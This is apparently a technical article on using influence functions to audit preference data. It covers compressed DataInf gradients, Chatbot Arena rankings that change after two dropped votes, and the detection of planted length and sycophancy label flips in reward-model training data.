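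Computing the gradients takes most of the time, and DataInf computes each one twice. Storing them would avoid the second computation, but each takes up 160 MB, which is impractical for a large dataset. Min and colleagues compress them with OPORP (one permutation and one random projection), a method from Li and Li (2023).

Take two gradients with eight numbers each,

u = (3, 0, −1, 2, 0, 1, 0, −2) and v = (2, 1, 0, 3, −1, 0, 1, −1),

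whose dot product is 14. First shuffle both in the same way, here into the order 4, 7, 1, 6, 8, 2, 3, 5. Then multiply both by the same random signs, here (+, +, −, +, +, −, −, +). The results are

(2, 0, −3, 1, −2, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −2, 0, −1, −1, 0, −1).

Finally, add up neighbors in bins of two, which leaves (2, −2, −2, 1) and (4, −2, −2, −1). Their dot product is 15.

Multiplying two bins gives two kinds of product. In the first, a number in u is multiplied by the number from the same position in v. Both have the same random sign attached, so the signs cancel and the product is always correct. In the second, the number in u is multiplied by the other number in v's bin, and the product is equally likely to be positive or negative. These unwanted products add noise but average to zero. With the shuffle above and other random signs, the answer could range from 7 to 21, with an average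 of exactly 14. The shuffle matters less than the signs, but it keeps large neighboring entries from regularly falling into the same bin.

The noise shrinks as the number of bins, k, grows. Li and Li derive its variance, and for two long, nearly perpendicular vectors the typical error is about |u||v|/√k. Min and colleagues use 65,536 bins, each the sum of about 640 numbers, so the error is around 0.4% of the product of the two lengths. That is small enough to detect a cosine of 0.1 between two gradients, but not a cosine of 0.001. The compressed scores should therefore be much more reliable at the extremes of the ranking, where a reviewer looks first, than in the middle.

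Li and Li also show that rescaling the compressed vectors to length 1 makes the estimated cosine more accurate, chiefly for similar vectors. Rescaling cuts the variance of the estimate by about 98% when the cosine is 0.9, but by only 3% when it is 0.1. Influence scores also depend on gradient lengths, so a program that rescaled the vectors would have to store each length separately.

### Storage and time

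Min and colleagues give the following figures for 100,000 training comparisons. The times assume 1,000 validation comparisons.

| | DataInf | DataInf with OPORP |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one gradient | 160 MB | 256 KB |
| Storage if every gradient is kept | 15.6 TB | 24.4 GB |
| Total time | 28.8 hours | 11.1 hours and 92 seconds |
| Time per comparison | 1.04 seconds | 0.40 seconds |

Computing and compressing the gradient takes nearly all of the 0.40 seconds. Calculating the score from the compressed vectors takes less than a thousandth of a second. At 0.40 seconds each, scoring the roughly 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic-HH would take 18 hours.

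Compressing the gradients saves much more time on the second run. A reviewer who looks first for length bias and then for flattery needs two validation sets, and DataInf would take another 28.8 hours for the second. With the compressed training gradients on disk, the new scores would take 92 seconds, plus perhaps seven minutes to compress 1,000 new validation gradients. Because the scores depend so much on the validation set, being able to change it quickly probably matters more than the 2.6-fold speedup on the first run. Retraining the reward model would still make the stored gradients obsolete.

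### How large the errors are

Kwon and colleagues prove that the error from swapping the average and the inverse grows at most with the square of the number of trained weights in a layer. Doubling the LoRA rank doubles that number, so it could quadruple the bound. This worst-case bound is a poor guide to the typical error, but it's a reason to prefer small adapters.

They also measured the error on RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to invert the matrix. On one sentence-pair dataset at rank 1, DataInf's scores correlated at 0.64 with the exact calculation, compared with 0.50 for gradient similarity and 0.45 for LiSSA. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4. A correlation of 0.64 is not high, and it doesn't include the errors from using G in place of the Hessian and treating each layer separately, because the "exact" calculation did both too.

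Nobody can do the exact calculation for a reward model at rank 16 on Llama-3-8B, so Min and colleagues compare their compressed scores with uncompressed DataInf scores. The correlation was 0.93 in their sycophancy experiment, and the AUC changed by no more than 0.006 in both of their detection experiments. Compression seems to change the results little. The comparison does not measure DataInf's own errors, which both sets of scores share. Min and colleagues rely on their success at detecting planted biases as evidence that those errors are tolerable.

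### How much a flipped pair counts

Replacing the Hessian with G has a particular effect on preference data. For a classification loss, statisticians justify the replacement with an identity that M. S. Bartlett published in 1953, which equates the expected second derivative with the expected outer product of gradients. The expectation runs over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. The preference loss shows what this involves. With probability σ(Δ) the drawn label matches the recorded one and the gradient is −(1 − σ(Δ))∇Δ. With probability 1 − σ(Δ) it is the opposite label and the gradient is σ(Δ)∇Δ. The average outer product is

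[σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))² + (1 − σ(Δ))σ(Δ)²] ∇Δ∇Δᵀ = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) ∇Δ∇Δᵀ.

Summed over the data, this is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the part of the Hessian that never curves downward. DataInf uses only the label in the dataset, and so its matrix contains (1 − σ(Δ))² ∇Δ∇Δᵀ. Heo and colleagues keep the two matrices apart, calling the first the Fisher and the second the empirical Fisher. The second weight is e^(−Δ) times the first:

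| Reward margin Δ | Gauss–Newton weight | DataInf weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.045 | 0.907 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |

Suppose 95 comparisons have a margin of 3, five have a margin of −3, and ∇Δ has the same length in all 100. The five badly fitted comparisons supply 5% of the curvature in the Gauss–Newton matrix and about 95% in DataInf's matrix. Many of the badly fitted comparisons could have flipped labels, and a reward model trained for several passes may fit most of the others comfortably.

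Too much weight on a flipped comparison can partly hide it. The matrix then seems steep along that comparison's own gradient, so its inverse discounts that direction. The toy example shows the effect, measured against the concise validation winner and with the ridge penalty as damping:

| Curvature | Flipped comparison 8 | Honest comparison 5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | +0.48 | +0.11 | 4.2 |
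| G, inverted exactly | +0.38 | +0.18 | 2.1 |
| DataInf | +1.08 | +0.21 | 5.1 |
| None (gradient similarity) | +1.72 | +0.23 | 7.5 |

Comparison 8 accounts for 21% of the data's curvature in the Hessian and 68% in G. Using G instead of the Hessian halves its lead over the honest comparison. DataInf restores the lead because swapping the order of averaging and inversion limits each comparison's contribution. The Sherman–Morrison formula reduces the component along a comparison's own gradient g by the fraction gᵀg / (λ + gᵀg), which can't exceed 1 no matter how badly the model fits that comparison.

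The choice of λ determines how evenly comparisons are weighted. Kwon and colleagues set it to a tenth of the average squared entry of the layer's gradients. In an adapter matrix with 65,536 weights, a typical gᵀg is then about 655,000 times λ, and even for a gradient 100 times shorter than usual, gᵀg/(λ + gᵀg) is 0.98. Nearly every comparison therefore counts equally. Flipped pairs no longer dominate, but a pair with a margin near zero counts no more than one with a margin of 3, whereas the Gauss–Newton matrix gives it more than five times the weight. With a larger λ, the (1 − σ(Δ))² weights return.

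This might help explain why DataInf found flipped labels about as well as the exact inverse of G, and sometimes better, when Kwon and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four text-classification datasets. DataInf also ran about 1,150 times faster. Kwon and colleagues suggest that correctly labeled but ambiguous examples, or the damping, may have made the exact version less accurate. Flipped examples would have the same effect if they made their own directions seem steep. The toy example is not much evidence for this, since its flipped comparison has by far the longest gradient and any method that takes length into account will rank it first.

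For preference data, correcting the weights would take almost no extra computation, because the reward model has already computed Δᵢ. Multiplying gᵢ by e^(Δᵢ/2) wherever it enters the curvature matrix turns G into the Gauss–Newton matrix. The gradient gₖ of the comparison being scored does not change.

### Newer methods

Since DataInf, research on influence functions for language models has explored ways to compress or avoid the large model's gradients. The slides *Speeding up TDA with GraSS* (2025), which cover the wider field of training data attribution, describe both LiSSA and DataInf as too slow to scale up. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) compresses gradients with dropout, which sets random entries to zero. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) avoids the large model's gradients by deriving a smaller model from it and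 calculating influence there. For DPO, Zhang and colleagues go further and replace gradients with quantities from forward passes.

Of these methods, the one by Heo and colleagues was applied to the largest models, OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It is designed to keep the gradient directions that matter most to influence scores, whereas OPORP mixes gradient entries at random. It first estimates the curvature of each layer as a product of two small matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then projects the training gradients onto the leading directions of that estimate and refines the choice of directions with principal component analysis. Finally, it stores the sign of each remaining coordinate as a single bit, plus one scale per weight matrix.

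The result takes up less than 16 KB per example, which would be under 1.6 GB for 100,000 comparisons. At that size, its scores matched the uncompressed ones about as well as those of rival methods that used over 100 times the storage. Heo and colleagues checked the scores against retraining only on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. For the larger models, they show that the compressed scores agree with those from the uncompressed formula, which could itself mispredict the results of retraining.

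None of these newer tests appears to involve a reward model. The closest work is probably *Uncertainty and Influence aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses influence with randomly projected LoRA gradients to select data for refining a reward model.

The method of Heo and colleagues can mathematically extend to comparisons because the Bradley–Terry model is a two-way choice between scores, so the identity behind their curvature estimate holds. The method would also avoid DataInf's weighting problem, since it draws labels from the model's probabilities, which for a comparison means picking the preferred response at random according to those probabilities. LoRA may be harder to accommodate, as Kwon and colleagues note that this kind of layer-by-layer curvature estimate depends heavily on the network's architecture and does not carry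 over easily to LoRA-tuned models. Both published studies of reward-model influence used LoRA-tuned models to save computing resources.

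## Which Chatbot Arena votes decide the ranking

Influence scores are easier to study on a chatbot leaderboard than on a neural reward model, because researchers can check the estimates exactly. Chatbot Arena ranks AI systems with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one score for all prompts. Huang and colleagues analyzed a public release of 57,477 votes on 64 systems. They fixed one score at 0, since only differences between scores matter, and estimated the other 63. The loss has a single minimum, a laptop can invert the 63 by 63 Hessian, and refitting the model without some of the votes takes little time.

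The aim was to find the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which system ranks first. Testing every group of votes is impossible, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes, or 0.1% of the total.

### From single votes to groups

Call the leader system 1 and the runner-up system 2, and consider a vote that system i won against system j. The margin Δ is the score of i minus the score of j. Putting the gap between systems 1 and 2 in place of the validation loss in the earlier derivation gives the estimated change in that gap when the vote is dropped:

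−(1 − σ(Δ)) (e₁ − e₂)ᵀ H⁻¹ (eᵢ − eⱼ).

Here eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) measures how surprising the vote was. It is 0.5 for a vote between equals and close to 1 for an upset. The rest of the formula measures how much a match between i and j affects the gap. A match that includes system 1 or 2 changes that system's score directly, while a match between two others affects the gap only through opponents they share. Consistent with this, whenever Huang and colleagues changed the set of top systems by dropping votes, every dropped vote involved at least one of the two systems that traded places.

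The method has four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the votes.
2. Estimate how dropping each vote would change the gap.
3. Add up the most negative effects until the total is large enough to close the gap.
4. Drop those votes, refit the model and see whether the order has changed.

To test the top five, the program repeats this for pairs with one system inside the top five and one outside, starting with the pairs whose scores are closest. An early version checked both the top spot and the top five in under three minutes on a laptop.

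The gap is a function of 57,477 vote weights, all equal to 1 at the start. Its first-order Taylor expansion around that point has one term for each vote and none for combinations of votes, so the estimated effect of a group of votes is the sum of their individual effects. By this estimate, the most damaging group of a given size is the votes at the top of the sorted list.

The expansion leaves out how each removal changes the effect of the next. Removing a group also removes its share of the curvature, H_G, so a more accurate estimate would multiply the group's summed gradients by (H − H_G)⁻¹ instead of H⁻¹. This makes almost no difference for a small group in a large dataset. For example, a system with 9,000 wins and 1,000 losses against an opponent whose score stays at 0 has a score of ln 9, or 2.197. Summing the effects predicts that dropping eight wins will lower the score by 0.00089,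 and refitting gives the same figure. A system with nine wins and one loss also has a score of 2.197, but dropping eight wins leaves it with one win and one loss, which lowers its score to 0. Summing the effects predicts a score of 1.31.

An error of that kind can make the method miss a group of votes that would change the ranking, so failing to find one doesn't prove that the ranking is robust. Statisticians call it masking when several data points have a large joint effect although none looks influential alone. One remedy, which Huang and colleagues left for later work, is to drop the most influential vote, refit, recalculate all the effects and repeat. If the method does find a group, refitting without those votes can prove that the ranking is fragile, because the refit doesn't depend on the approximation. Refitting confirmed the predicted change of leader in all nine datasets tested,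 including one of tennis results and one of basketball results.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Dropping two votes, or 0.003% of the total, made the top two systems on Chatbot Arena trade places. Changing which systems were in the top three required dropping 29 votes. Changing the top five required dropping three, and changing the top ten required dropping one. For these counts, a tie was scored as half a win for each system, as on Chatbot Arena. In an earlier analysis that discarded ties, changing the leader required dropping nine of 39,716 votes.

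Removing votes at random has much less effect. When Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In the other eight datasets, the leader stayed the same in every trial.

The ranking seems fragile mainly because the leading systems were nearly tied. After the researchers removed every match involving the runner-up, changing the leader took 38 votes instead of two. After they removed the matches of the second- to fifth-place systems, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the votes.

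Collecting more votes would not necessarily make the ranking less sensitive to dropped votes. In a 2026 keynote abstract, Huang and colleagues attribute this kind of sensitivity to a low signal-to-noise ratio and note that it does not disappear with more data. For example, if one of two systems wins 50.1% of their matches, dropping 0.2% of all votes, each a win for the leader, makes them even, whether that is two votes out of 1,000 or 2,000 out of a million. With a million votes, the lead would be about two standard errors, enough to pass a conventional significance test, but dropping the same 0.2% would still erase it.

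Confidence intervals offer only partial protection because they describe how much a score would vary under random sampling. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that places one system below another only if their intervals do not overlap, so several systems can share first place. Dropping 29 votes moved another system into the tie for first.

MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust than Chatbot Arena's. Changing its top-ranked model required dropping 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. MT-Bench uses carefully written multi-turn questions, and most of its 58 human judges were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and questions about reasoning and math produce clearer winners.

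The judges' expertise probably does not explain the whole difference between the two datasets. On versions with AI judges, changing the leader took 1.7% of the votes on MT-Bench and 0.02% on Chatbot Arena, so most of the difference remained without any human experts. The top two systems also differed. On Chatbot Arena they were two previews of GPT-4 released within months of each other, while on MT-Bench they were GPT-4 and Claude-v1. Excluding ties, the MT-Bench leader won 63% of its direct matches against the runner-up, compared with 55% for the Chatbot Arena leader.

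### What the decisive votes looked like

Removing just two votes from Chatbot Arena moved a GPT-4 preview into first place. In both votes, the preview had lost to a much weaker system.

One user asked how to write Python classes that other people could install with pip, Python's package installer. GPT-4 gave code and commands for every step up to publication. Vicuna-13b gave a shorter outline that broke off mid-word, and the user voted for it. The other user, a computer science student, wanted challenging C++ projects for a CV. GPT-4 suggested a memory allocator, a compiler and a physics engine, among others. The student voted for StripedHyena-Nous-7b, which suggested chatbots, recommendation systems and phone apps, few of which call for C++.

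Huang and colleagues gave both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model. It favored GPT-4's answer each time and rated the difference between the answers 4.5 for one pair and 5 for the other, on a scale where 5 means that one answer is clearly better. Tamara Broderick, the senior researcher on the project, said in the MIT News article *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that such users may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better, and that nobody can find out which explanation is right.

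The votes that decided fifth place, by contrast, were between very similar answers. In the analysis without ties, Qwen1.5-72b-chat held that place because of five wins over a GPT-4 preview. When a user asked whether a transformer can take custom embeddings, for example, both models began with the same sentence, and a vote for either answer would have been reasonable.

### Dropping, adding and flipping

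Adding new votes or reversing existing ones can also change a ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses the same influence estimates to compare these changes with deleting votes.

As for any relabeled comparison, dividing the estimated effect of dropping a vote by 1 − σ(Δ) gives the estimated effect of flipping it. For the gap between the top two systems, that is

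−(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ H⁻¹ (eᵢ − eⱼ),

and how surprising the vote was no longer matters. Reversing a routine win changes the gap as much as reversing an upset with the same winner and loser would.

The table gives the number of votes that was enough to change the leader. The results for flips and additions come from Oyarhoseini and colleagues, who stopped searching at 5% of the dataset. For the additions in this table, they could choose the winner of each added match freely.

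| Dataset | Votes | Dropped (Huang and colleagues) | Dropped (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Flipped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | none found |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | none found |
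| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | none found |

In the search by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, changing the ranking always took fewer votes by flipping them than by dropping them, and exactly half as many on Vision Arena and MT-Bench. That ratio makes sense for direct matches between two rival models, because flipping a vote moves a win from one to the other, while dropping it only removes the win.

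The two counts of dropped votes differ, most of all on WebDev Arena, and the reason is unclear. Both research groups refitted the model after removing the votes, so the lower count is the better guide, though an even smaller set of votes may be enough to change the ranking.

A stricter test requires the challenger's entire confidence interval to lie above that of the system it overtakes. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on Chatbot Arena, meeting this test took 19 dropped votes instead of two, or 12 flipped votes instead of one. Across the datasets, the stricter test required 13 times as many changes on average.

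Thirty flips chosen to disturb the whole Chatbot Arena order as much as possible left most of it intact. They lowered Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, to about 0.985. With 64 systems, that means about 15 of the 2,016 pairs changed order. The ranking changed more when Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted every match of the most influential system, which made up 6.2% of the votes. Twenty-eight other systems changed places, one of them by ten ranks. For groups this large, the researchers followed the sum with a Newton step calculated from the remaining votes.

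### Influential and mistaken votes

The two votes that decided first place were probably mistakes, but their influence scores do not show that, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the names of the winner and the loser. If Vicuna-13b beat the same GPT-4 preview in ten matches, all ten votes would have the same influence score, and dropping any one of them would have the same effect on the ranking, whether the users compared the answers carefully or clicked at random.

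A surprising result is some evidence that the vote was a mistake. Suppose users click on the wrong answer in 10% of votes. If a strong system gives the better answer 95% of the time against a weak one, 68% of its recorded losses are wrong clicks. Between equally good systems, only 10% of recorded losses are. The influence score for dropping a vote depends on both how surprising the vote is and how much the match affects the gap, so a high-scoring vote may be a likely mistake or an ordinary vote in an important match. The single vote that decided tenth place was a win by Gemini Pro over Mixtral-8x7B, its closest rival, so there is little reason to suspect a mistake.

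Oyarhoseini and colleagues found no consistent relation between surprise and influence across the effects they measured. Votes that were influential when flipped tended to come from close contests and from matches that linked different parts of the network of opponents. When rankings are fragile, they recommend reporting them cautiously, delaying updates or collecting more data, and they advise against treating influential votes as invalid. Their estimates can also help choose which matches to collect next. On Chatbot Arena, adding 25 well-chosen votes lowered a measure of overall uncertainty by about 1%, roughly ten times as much as dropping or flipping the same number.

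Deleting the influential votes would also be a poor correction. The search finds only votes that keep the current leader ahead, so it misses equally careless votes that helped the runner-up. Removing only the first kind would bias the ranking toward the runner-up, even if every deleted vote were a mistake. A fair review would have to apply the same standard to votes for both models.

### From 63 scores to millions of weights

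Reward models use the same preference loss, so the formula for one comparison and the rule for adding up effects also apply to them, but the approximations behind both are less reliable. Chatbot Arena has about 900 votes for every score it estimates, while the reward model of Min and colleagues has 42 million trained weights, or about 420 for each comparison in a dataset of 100,000. With so many weights per comparison, a single comparison can supply much of the curvature in its own direction, as in the example with nine wins and one loss, and adding up separate effects can give inaccurate estimates even for fairly small groups.

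Refitting is also a weaker check for reward models, because a different random seed alone can change the retrained model. Researchers would need several expensive training runs to separate that effect from the effect of removing the comparisons.

The 0.003% figure does not apply to reward modeling either. When two models have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in those scores can switch which one ranks first, but a validation loss averages over many comparisons and has no such threshold. Best-of-N selection does have one, since a small change in the reward model can reverse the order of two responses with nearly equal scores.

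Reward models have one advantage over the leaderboard because they take the prompt and both responses as input. Two votes with the same winning and losing systems can therefore have different influence scores. For example, a vote for an answer that breaks off mid-word can stand out as harmful if trusted comparisons consistently favor complete answers.

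## Planted length and sycophancy bias in Anthropic's helpfulness data

Nobody knows which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so it is hard to measure how well a detector finds them. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, but they could judge them only by the language models trained on the results. They could not measure what share of the errors each method found or how often it flagged correct labels. Min and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors. They reversed some labels in Anthropic-HH so that the longer or more flattering response was marked as preferred, trained reward models on the altered data and checked whether the reversed labels received the most harmful influence scores.

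### Planting the flips

Each experiment used 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH. To plant length bias, Min and colleagues took 20% of the comparisons and reversed the label wherever the chosen response had fewer tokens than the rejected one. This changed 984 labels, or 6.56% of the dataset. The result resembles a dataset split evenly among five labelers, one of whom always picks the longer response.

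Sycophancy is harder to plant than length because a program can't count it. Min and colleagues had two 2024 AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, rate each response from 1 (neutral or balanced) to 5 (highly biased toward the user's opinion, for example by agreeing with a dangerous statement), and averaged the two ratings. They then reversed the label wherever the chosen response was rated lower than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points. This changed about 626 labels, or 4.17%.

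These ratings agreed only weakly with human judgment. Two of the researchers rated 100 responses, and Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.32 between their ratings and the AI ratings. It was 0.40 between the two researchers, so the AI models did nearly as well as a second person, but people disagree a lot on this task. Min and colleagues also tuned the rating prompt to raise the agreement, so it may be lower on new responses.

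The small gaps make this worse. Each score is an average of two whole numbers, so every gap below 1.5 is either half a point or one point, and a half-point gap can come from one AI model rating one response a point higher. Some of the planted flips probably reward a response that a person would not find more flattering, and no flattery detector could find those. The published rule also fits the number of flips poorly. The less sycophantic response won 16% of the validation comparisons, a rate that would give about 2,400 such comparisons in a training set of this size. Most of those should have small gaps, yet only 626 labels changed.

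The validation sets came from held-out Anthropic-HH comparisons. For length, Min and colleagues put the 2,629 comparisons in which the chosen response was shorter in a Concise set and the other 3,492 in a Verbose set. For sycophancy, they put 171 comparisons in which the chosen response had the lower sycophancy rating in a Less Sycophantic set and 150 in which it had the higher rating in a More Sycophantic set. The remaining 750 were apparently ties.

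Nobody rechecked the labels in these sets. A comparison entered the Concise set because a crowdworker preferred the shorter response, rightly or wrongly. If longer responses tend to be better, mistaken labels should be somewhat more common in the Concise set than in the Verbose set.

The reward models were Llama-3-8B with LoRA adapters, trained for four passes over the data, and the influence scores came from DataInf with compressed gradients.

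### Influence scores against other detectors

Min and colleagues compared influence with four other ways of ranking the comparisons. Self-confidence ranks them by the probability the reward model gives their labels, lowest first, which is the same as sorting by training loss. Entropy uses the reward model's uncertainty about which response is better. The other two methods measure how far the network's internal activations for both responses lie from those of the validation comparisons. Mahalanobis distance measures this from the whole validation set, and nearest neighbors measures it from the k-th closest comparison.

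The table gives three measures. Average precision looks at each planted flip in the ranked list, takes the share of comparisons up to and including that point that were planted, and averages those shares. A random order would give about 0.066 for length and 0.042 for sycophancy. TNR80 is the share of unflipped comparisons that a detector does not flag when its threshold is set to catch 80% of the flips. A random order would give 0.20.

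| Detector | Length: AUC | Average precision | TNR80 | Sycophancy: AUC | Average precision | TNR80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.664 | 0.711 | 0.121 | 0.489 |
| Self-confidence | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.361 | 0.585 | 0.064 | 0.297 |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.045 | 0.278 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.277 | 0.560 | 0.052 | 0.237 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.303 | 0.533 | 0.047 | 0.230 |

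Influence was clearly the best of the five methods on both tasks. The two distance methods did poorly, even though Min and colleagues reported each one at whichever of the network's 32 layers gave the highest AUC on the planted flips. These methods may have done poorly because reversing a label only swaps two ordinary responses, which leaves no unusual text for a distance measure to detect.

Self-confidence is the more informative comparison. It uses only how badly the reward model fits a label, while influence also uses the direction in which the label pushes the model. The gap between 0.616 and 0.800 is roughly the improvement from using that direction.

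GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro also served as detectors. After three worked examples in which the unbiased response won, each model read a conversation and its two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. A label was flagged if the model chose the other response. This gives a yes or no for each comparison rather than a ranking, so there is no AUC. For length bias, influence analysis found 5.3 percentage points more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o and 25.6 points more than Gemini at the same false-alarm rate. For sycophancy, it found 14.8 and 11.9 points more, respectively. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples instead of three did not help.

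The AI judges had a harder task than this comparison suggests. They were asked only which response was more helpful, not which was longer or more flattering, while the influence scores were computed using a validation set built to expose the planted bias. If GPT-4o spotted a real mistake by one of Anthropic's crowdworkers, the test counted it as a false alarm.

### The reviewer's workload

Because planted flips were rare, a reviewer would have to read many comparisons to find them, even using a detector with a fairly good AUC. At the threshold that catches 80% of the 984 length flips (787), the detector also flags 33.6% of the 14,016 unflipped comparisons (about 4,700). That makes about 5,500 comparisons to read, more than a third of the dataset, and 14% of them would be planted flips.

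For sycophancy, the list would have about 7,800 comparisons (52% of the dataset), and 500 of those would be planted flips. Its precision would be 6.4%, compared with 4.2% for comparisons picked at random.

| Order of review | Read to catch 80% of length flips | Precision | Read to catch 80% of sycophancy flips | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 5,500 | 14% | 7,800 | 6% |
| Self-confidence | 9,700 | 8% | 10,600 | 5% |
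| Random | 12,000 | 7% | 12,000 | 4% |

Someone with less time would read only the top of the list, where precision is higher. Three of the four most harmful comparisons in the length experiment were planted flips. In the sycophancy experiment, only one of the top four was a planted flip, though Min and colleagues judged that all four favored agreement with the user. In one of them, a user thanks the assistant for analyzing a story. The label favored a response that offers sympathy for the user's unhappy experience and advice about romantic relationships over one that is just "You're welcome!"

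Planted errors can be much easier to find in simpler data. Jørgensen and colleagues used influence functions to catch over 90% of mislabeled handwritten digits with fewer than 1% false alarms, but on chest X-rays the scores of mislabeled and correctly labeled images overlapped far more. They attribute this to limited training data, a more complex model and a Hessian that covered only the last layer. Preference data add another difficulty because a flipped preference, unlike a mislabeled digit, often isn't clearly wrong.

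Some of the false alarms are real errors in the original labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH. On about a quarter of the training comparisons, the models on average preferred the rejected response, even after training on the opposite label. GPT-4 agreed with the labels on 16% of the 500 held-out comparisons where the models most strongly disagreed with the labels, and on 96% of the 500 where the models most strongly agreed with them.

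If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, about 1,200 of the 4,700 false alarms in the length experiment would be real labeling errors even if influence were no better than chance at finding them. People who checked the top-ranked comparisons in the unaltered data found many mislabeled ones. So 14% is the right figure for the planted bias, but it understates how useful the list would be.

### Changing the validation set

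As in the toy example, a poorly chosen validation set could hide the flipped labels. When Min and colleagues replaced the Concise set with the Verbose set, the AUC for length flips fell from 0.800 to 0.202. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the planted flips ranked toward the helpful end, so a reviewer working from the harmful end would have found fewer of them than by picking comparisons at random.

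The two figures are nearly symmetric around 0.5, since 1 − 0.202 is 0.798. If the scores mainly measured whether a label was right, they should have ranked the flips as harmful with both sets, because people had preferred the chosen response in each. Min and colleagues suggest that the scores captured verbosity more than quality with the Verbose set. The symmetry implies that they did so to about the same degree with the Concise set, where it happened to help.

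Using the Concise and Verbose sets together still detected some of the flips, but less well than using the Concise set alone. An ordinary validation sample is also a mixture, since people preferred the longer response in 57% of the validation comparisons. A developer would have reason to remove those comparisons only if they already suspected length bias, which is part of what the analysis is meant to reveal.

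The validation set can be small. With random subsets of the Concise set, the AUC stopped improving at about 50 comparisons, and for sycophancy at about 100. That makes the method practical, since an expert could label 50 comparisons in an afternoon. Fifty unverified crowdworker labels are enough to show that shorter responses should win, but they contain many errors and cover few topics, so they can hardly define good quality in general. The method may therefore be learning a preference for short responses rather than for general quality.

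The source of the validation comparisons matters more than their number. Min and colleagues built a second concise set from HelpSteer2, with 145 comparisons in which the response rated as more helpful was also the shorter one. With this set, the AUC fell to 0.620, barely above the 0.616 for self-confidence. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real ChatGPT users and range from a bare "c#" to long lists of instructions, and a newer model wrote the responses, whereas Anthropic-HH mostly has simple questions. A direction that represents "shorter is better" for one kind of conversation apparently carries over only partly to the other, which makes it harder to reuse one expert validation set on many datasets.

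### Bias or only length

In every planted length flip, the longer response is the chosen one. A reviewer could therefore catch all 984 without a reward model by flagging every comparison in which the longer response was chosen. Min and colleagues' baselines include neither this rule nor a ranking by difference in length.

The published counts give an approximate false-alarm rate for the rule. In the 3,000 comparisons that received the length bias, the longer response was already the preferred one in 2,016. In the other 12,000, the longer response won between 57% of the time, as in the validation data, and 67%, as the number of planted flips implies. In total, the rule would flag 8,900 to 10,100 unflipped comparisons, or 63% to 72% of them.

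For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the share of flips caught and the share of unflipped comparisons left alone. That gives 0.64 to 0.68, higher than any of the four baselines in the table and than influence with the HelpSteer2 validation set. Ranking by the size of the length difference would do about as well if the length differences are similar whichever response people prefer. Oprea and Bâra found that simple features of Anthropic-HH responses, including length, individually have only weak effects on preferences, so there is little reason to expect length alone to reach 0.80.

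Influence with the Concise set did reach 0.80, so it used something besides which response was longer. How much can be bounded. Let s be the share of unflipped comparisons in which the shorter response won. The overall AUC is then

AUC = s · A_short + (1 − s) · A_long,

where A_short is the probability that a planted flip ranks above an unflipped comparison won by the shorter response, and A_long is the same probability for one won by the longer response. A_short cannot exceed 1. With s between 0.28 and 0.37, A_long must be at least 0.68 to 0.72. Even among comparisons with a longer winner, then, the scores separated planted flips from original labels moderately well.

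Detecting wrong labels cannot explain the whole result either. Suppose a share e of the original labels is wrong, and that errors are equally common among the comparisons chosen for flipping. Flipping a wrong label corrects it, so after flipping, a share 1 − e of the flipped labels is wrong, compared with a share e of the unflipped ones. A perfect detector of wrong labels would therefore have an AUC of 1 − e on this test. If a quarter of the original labels in Anthropic-HH are wrong, its AUC would be 0.75, which is lower than the AUC influence achieved.

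The most likely explanation is that the scores combine the two kinds of information. A planted flip pushes the model toward longer responses, and the model may also fit it badly because its label contradicts what people preferred. Both effects raise the flip's score. Using the Verbose set changes the sign of the score but not its size, which would explain why 0.800 became 0.202.

A detector that takes much less compute could use the same two pieces by putting all comparisons with a longer winner first and sorting them by the reward model's confidence. If confidence works as well within that group as it does overall, the AUC would be 0.72 to 0.76. This rough estimate suggests that gradients add only a little when detecting a bias that a program can measure directly. Reporting the AUC on only the comparisons with a longer winner would show how much they add.

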